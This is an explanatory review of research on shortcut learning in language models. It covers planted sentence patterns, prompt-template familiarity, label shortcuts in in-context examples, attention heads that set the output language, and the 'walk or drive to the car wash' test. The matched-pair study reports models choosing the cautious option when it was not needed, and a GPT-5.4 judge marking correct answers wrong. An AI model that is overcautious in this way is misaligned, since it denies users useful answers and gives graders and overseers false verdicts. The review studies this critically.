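They then swapped patterns between subjects, for instance by putting a city and its country into the pattern used only for genres in training. Each exact pattern means only that two things are related, so the swap should not affect a model that has learned the fact. The table gives the accuracy of OLMo-2 Instruct with the subject's own pattern and with another subject's.

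| Variant | 1B parameters | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The swap roughly halved accuracy on exact prompts, but reversing the meaning barely changed it. Both results suggest that the models had associated the facts with the form of the sentence.

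By the paper's criteria, a model that relies on the pattern should do well on both antonym and disfluent prompts, as long as the pattern belongs to the subject, but OLMo-2 got at most 24% of the disfluent prompts right. The sequence of parts of speech therefore can't be the only cue, and the models probably also needed wording that resembled the training sentences.

### The same test without planted patterns

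To test models as released, Shaib and colleagues took prompt templates from FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning data. They used three of its tasks: judging the sentiment of short texts, natural language inference and summarising news articles. If a model answered an item correctly with a template's exact wording, they counted that template as familiar for the item, and otherwise as unfamiliar. They then repeated the test with the other four variants. These are the accuracies for synonyms on the first two tasks, with familiar templates first:

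| Model | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 |

The accuracy of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick on sentiment did not drop when prompts used synonyms, and it rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when they were paraphrased. On inference, none of the four prompt variants changed its accuracy by more than 0.04. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, but a model that understood the task under any wording could give the same result. Llama's sentiment scores did fall from 0.67 to 0.22 on antonym prompts and from 0.83 to 0.56 on disfluent ones. GPT-4o's score on disfluent sentiment prompts stayed at 0.50.

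The sorting step probably creates part of the drop. A model that gets an item right with one wording is likely to get it right again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever features it relies on. Some samples also look very small, since Llama's four sentiment scores on familiar templates are all multiples of 1/6 and its four on unfamiliar templates are all multiples of 1/9.

Of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on the sentiment and inference datasets, so Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama results speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

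### Examples in the prompt

The examples in a prompt can also contain a shortcut, which the model may pick up through in-context learning. Suppose a prompt shows eight pairs of premises and hypotheses, and "not" appears in exactly the four hypotheses that don't follow from their premises. Checking for "not" would then label all eight examples correctly, just as real inference would.

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, cite earlier work that found models learning shortcuts this way. They balanced the labels in their own prompts to limit the effect, and tested whether examples would remove a shortcut the model already had. They used 1,000 sentence pairs from HANS, where a model that relies on word overlap answers "follows" too often, and measured the gap in accuracy between pairs where the second sentence follows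 from the first and pairs where it doesn't.

With no examples, ChatGPT scored 72.2% with a gap of 26.3 points, which works out to about 85% on pairs that follow and 59% on the rest. Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned model from Google, had a gap of 54.8 points because it was right on every pair that follows but on only 45% of the others.

With 16 examples, the gap shrank to 15.9 points for ChatGPT and 49.3 for Flan-T5, but grew from 32.5 to 40.1 for Alpaca-7B. ChatGPT's improvement is uncertain, because another run with 16 examples and ordinary instructions had a gap of 23.1 points.

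The labels mattered more. With ordinary instructions and the labels "Yes" and "No", ChatGPT's gap stayed between 20 and 27 points, whether the prompt had 4 examples or 64. Sun and colleagues then removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary codes such as "A4" and "B6". With 64 examples, the gap fell to 0.5 points and accuracy was 76.1%. With 4, accuracy was 58.1%, presumably because so few examples left the task unclear. When they removed the instructions but kept "Yes" and "No", the gap was 15 points with 32 examples and 2.4 with 64.

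Familiar instructions and labels may trigger an association the model learned in earlier training between overlapping words in the inference task and the answer "yes". Without those instructions and labels, the model has to learn the task from the examples.

*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) examines how examples set the language of a model's output. Models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families received five example translations and a new sentence, with no instruction and no mention of a language, so they had to infer the target language from the examples.

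To find out which attention heads carry this information, they replaced the example translations with correct translations into a mixture of other languages. They then ran the model on this corrupted prompt while setting one head's activation to its average over intact prompts. If that made the correct next token more probable, the head carried some of the missing information. Only 5 to 10 heads, less than 1% of the total, had a large effect.

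A second corruption, which used examples in the right language but with the wrong meaning, pointed to a mostly different set of heads. Of the heads that ranked in the top 5% for at least one of the two corruptions, only 13% did so for both.

### Wrong-language output

Because different heads handle language and meaning, a model can translate the meaning correctly but write in the wrong language. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the language heads, the models could no longer write in the requested language. The paper describes wrong-language output as one of the most common failures when large language models translate, but its source is a 2024 study, which doesn't show how often the newest models make this mistake.

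Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, asked Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, to summarize news articles in five languages. The model often replied in English, even though the instructions were in the same language as the article. The researchers tried to correct this by switching off some of the model's attention heads.

They first measured how much each head matters for English. In principle, this means switching off one head at a time and measuring how much worse the model predicts English text. To avoid a separate run for each head, they multiplied each head's output by a number m, normally 1, and used the gradient of the loss L to estimate the effect. A head's score is the average of

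|m · ∂L/∂m|,

counting only the cases where the gradient is negative, which are those where weakening the head would raise the loss.

They then switched off the highest-scoring English heads, 5% of them for Spanish and Vietnamese and 1% for Hindi, Japanese and Thai.

| Language | Summaries in the right language (%) | Summary quality |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 67 → 100 | 57.4 → 71.7 |
| Vietnamese | 35 → 100 | 50.2 → 80.3 |
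| Hindi | 74 → 100 | 70.2 → 85.6 |
| Japanese | 99 → 100 | 81.5 → 81.5 |
| Thai | 78 → 100 | 59.0 → 69.1 |

The quality score compares each summary with a human-written one in the article's language, so some of the increase comes simply from writing in that language.

Each percentage comes from 100 articles, so even when the model made no errors, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. For this test, Liu and colleagues do not report the effect of switching off the same number of random heads. In the Thai prompt they show, the instruction is in Thai but does not say which language to use, so the model failed to follow an implied request, which is a milder fault than ignoring a tag for Thai.

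They attribute the English summaries to the large share of English in the pretraining text. In the translation models, how often a language appeared as output did not explain the errors well, because the errors almost disappeared with two centric languages. Mistral was not pretrained on a set of language pairs, so that result may not apply to it. Switching off heads shows that the model could write in the right language, but not why it wrote in English instead.

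### Inconsistent answers to easy questions

Recent models still get some very easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least sometimes and solving it reliably ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

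These figures don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if a model got it wrong at least once. They tried each question four times on each of five models in May and June 2026.

The inconsistency also doesn't prove that the models use shortcuts. If a model gets a random 3% of its answers wrong, it gets four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5% of the time. A model that follows a shortcut can also be perfectly consistent, like the BERT copy that got every subject-object swap in HANS wrong.

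To show that a model has learned a shortcut, researchers must connect the model's wrong answers to a cue. Yang and colleagues did this by planting cues in their arithmetic data, such as whether the answer appeared at an odd or even position in the working.

In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Shortcuts might contribute to these errors. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 misleading visual correlations and found that even the best models often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with correlations the models had not seen before but lowered their overall performance. Other visual errors may just come from poor perception, such as misreading a small letter.

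### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. The short distance is an obvious candidate for the cue behind this answer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested whether distance was responsible. They asked seven open models the question with distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and recorded

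s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is close. If a model fully took the car into account, s would be negative at every distance to the car wash. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as for the coffee shop. Needing the car lowered the whole curve, by between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model.

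At 100 metres, six of the seven models still preferred walking. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but its answers depended on distance in the same way. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it only slightly preferred walking (s was about 0.9). Needing the car lowered s by about 2.5, which made it negative, so the model chose to drive.

A model could also output "drive" just because driving seems the safer answer. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", so the object is no longer too heavy to carry. A model that uses the requirement should choose the cautious option in the first prompt and the convenient one in the second. Their selectivity score is the difference between how often a model chooses the cautious option in the first prompts and in the second.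 A model that always chooses the cautious option gets every first prompt right but has a selectivity of zero.

| Model | Cautious option when needed (%) | Cautious option when not needed (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87 | 24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 0.41 |
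| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 0.87 |

The human score is somewhat flattering, because Li and colleagues kept only prompts on which the raters largely agreed.

All ten models in the full test were too cautious more often than they missed a requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 was never wrong when the requirement applied, but ranked fourth on selectivity. Misses were most common in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. The models chose correctly in 73% of these cases, compared with 92% to 100% for the other kinds of case. They chose to drive only 46% of the time when the task was to get new tyres fitted across the street.

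The answers change with the distance but often not with the requirement, which is better evidence of a shortcut than inconsistency is. However, nobody has traced the behaviour to particular training data. Some of the models may also have been trained on the car wash question before Li and colleagues tested them in July 2026.

The researchers tried three prompts designed to fix the problem on each of four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first had raised its score on an earlier, less controlled test from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the matched pairs, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04, because the model became even more cautious when it didn't need to be.

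Automatic grading can also hide the difference. When the rubric mentioned the hidden requirement, a GPT-5.4 judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on prompts where the requirement did not apply.

### Size, tuning and newer versions

Larger models are not reliably less prone to shortcuts. Swapping sentence patterns lowered OLMo-2's accuracy on exact prompts by 0.51 at 1 billion parameters, 0.41 at 7 billion and 0.54 at 13 billion. In the car wash test, the preference for walking did not shrink steadily with size either. Larger pretrained models did better on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI, but they had learned from training pairs that contradicted the shortcut. The OLMo-2 training set gave each type of fact only one pattern, so a larger model had no counterexamples to learn from.

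The effect of instruction tuning is less clear. Sun and colleagues blame it for the word-overlap shortcut because only the tuned models had large gaps. But LLaMA-7B, the untuned model behind Alpaca, scored only 56.7% with examples, and a model that mostly guesses would have no gap. T5-XXL is better evidence because it scored 69.5% without examples and had no gap, while its tuned version, Flan-T5-XXL, scored 72.6% with a gap of 54.8 points. Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in OLMo-2 with and without instruction tuning, so tuning did not prevent the models from learning the planted link.

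Many of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, including Flan-T5, GPT-4o, Mistral-7B and the 2024 version of ChatGPT. Those results are weak evidence of how often current models use word overlap, depend on sentence patterns or drift into English. The matched pairs include much newer models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have released later versions of those too.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared successive model versions. They used "shortcut" in a different sense, to mean reaching the right answer to a hard science or mathematics problem by guessing, searching or recalling a formula when the problem called for a derivation. The share of correct answers reached this way ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

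Some of these methods are sound. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby primes until the product matched. A number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves that the answer is right. Ren and colleagues still count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory they wanted to test. Their measure doesn't test whether a method fails on other problems, as a shortcut in the usual sense would.

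The share of all solutions that used such methods mostly fell in newer versions:

| Family | Share of solutions, oldest to newest (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5, 39.1, 37.0 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7, 14.9, 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3, 43.2, 20.4, 35.2 |

A different model judged each family, so the rows are not comparable. The judging is also imprecise. In the main study, a panel of models agreed with human experts on 75% of solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed so many shortcuts. But if those error rates held everywhere, the panel would overstate any true rate below about 30%, because false alarms would outnumber misses.
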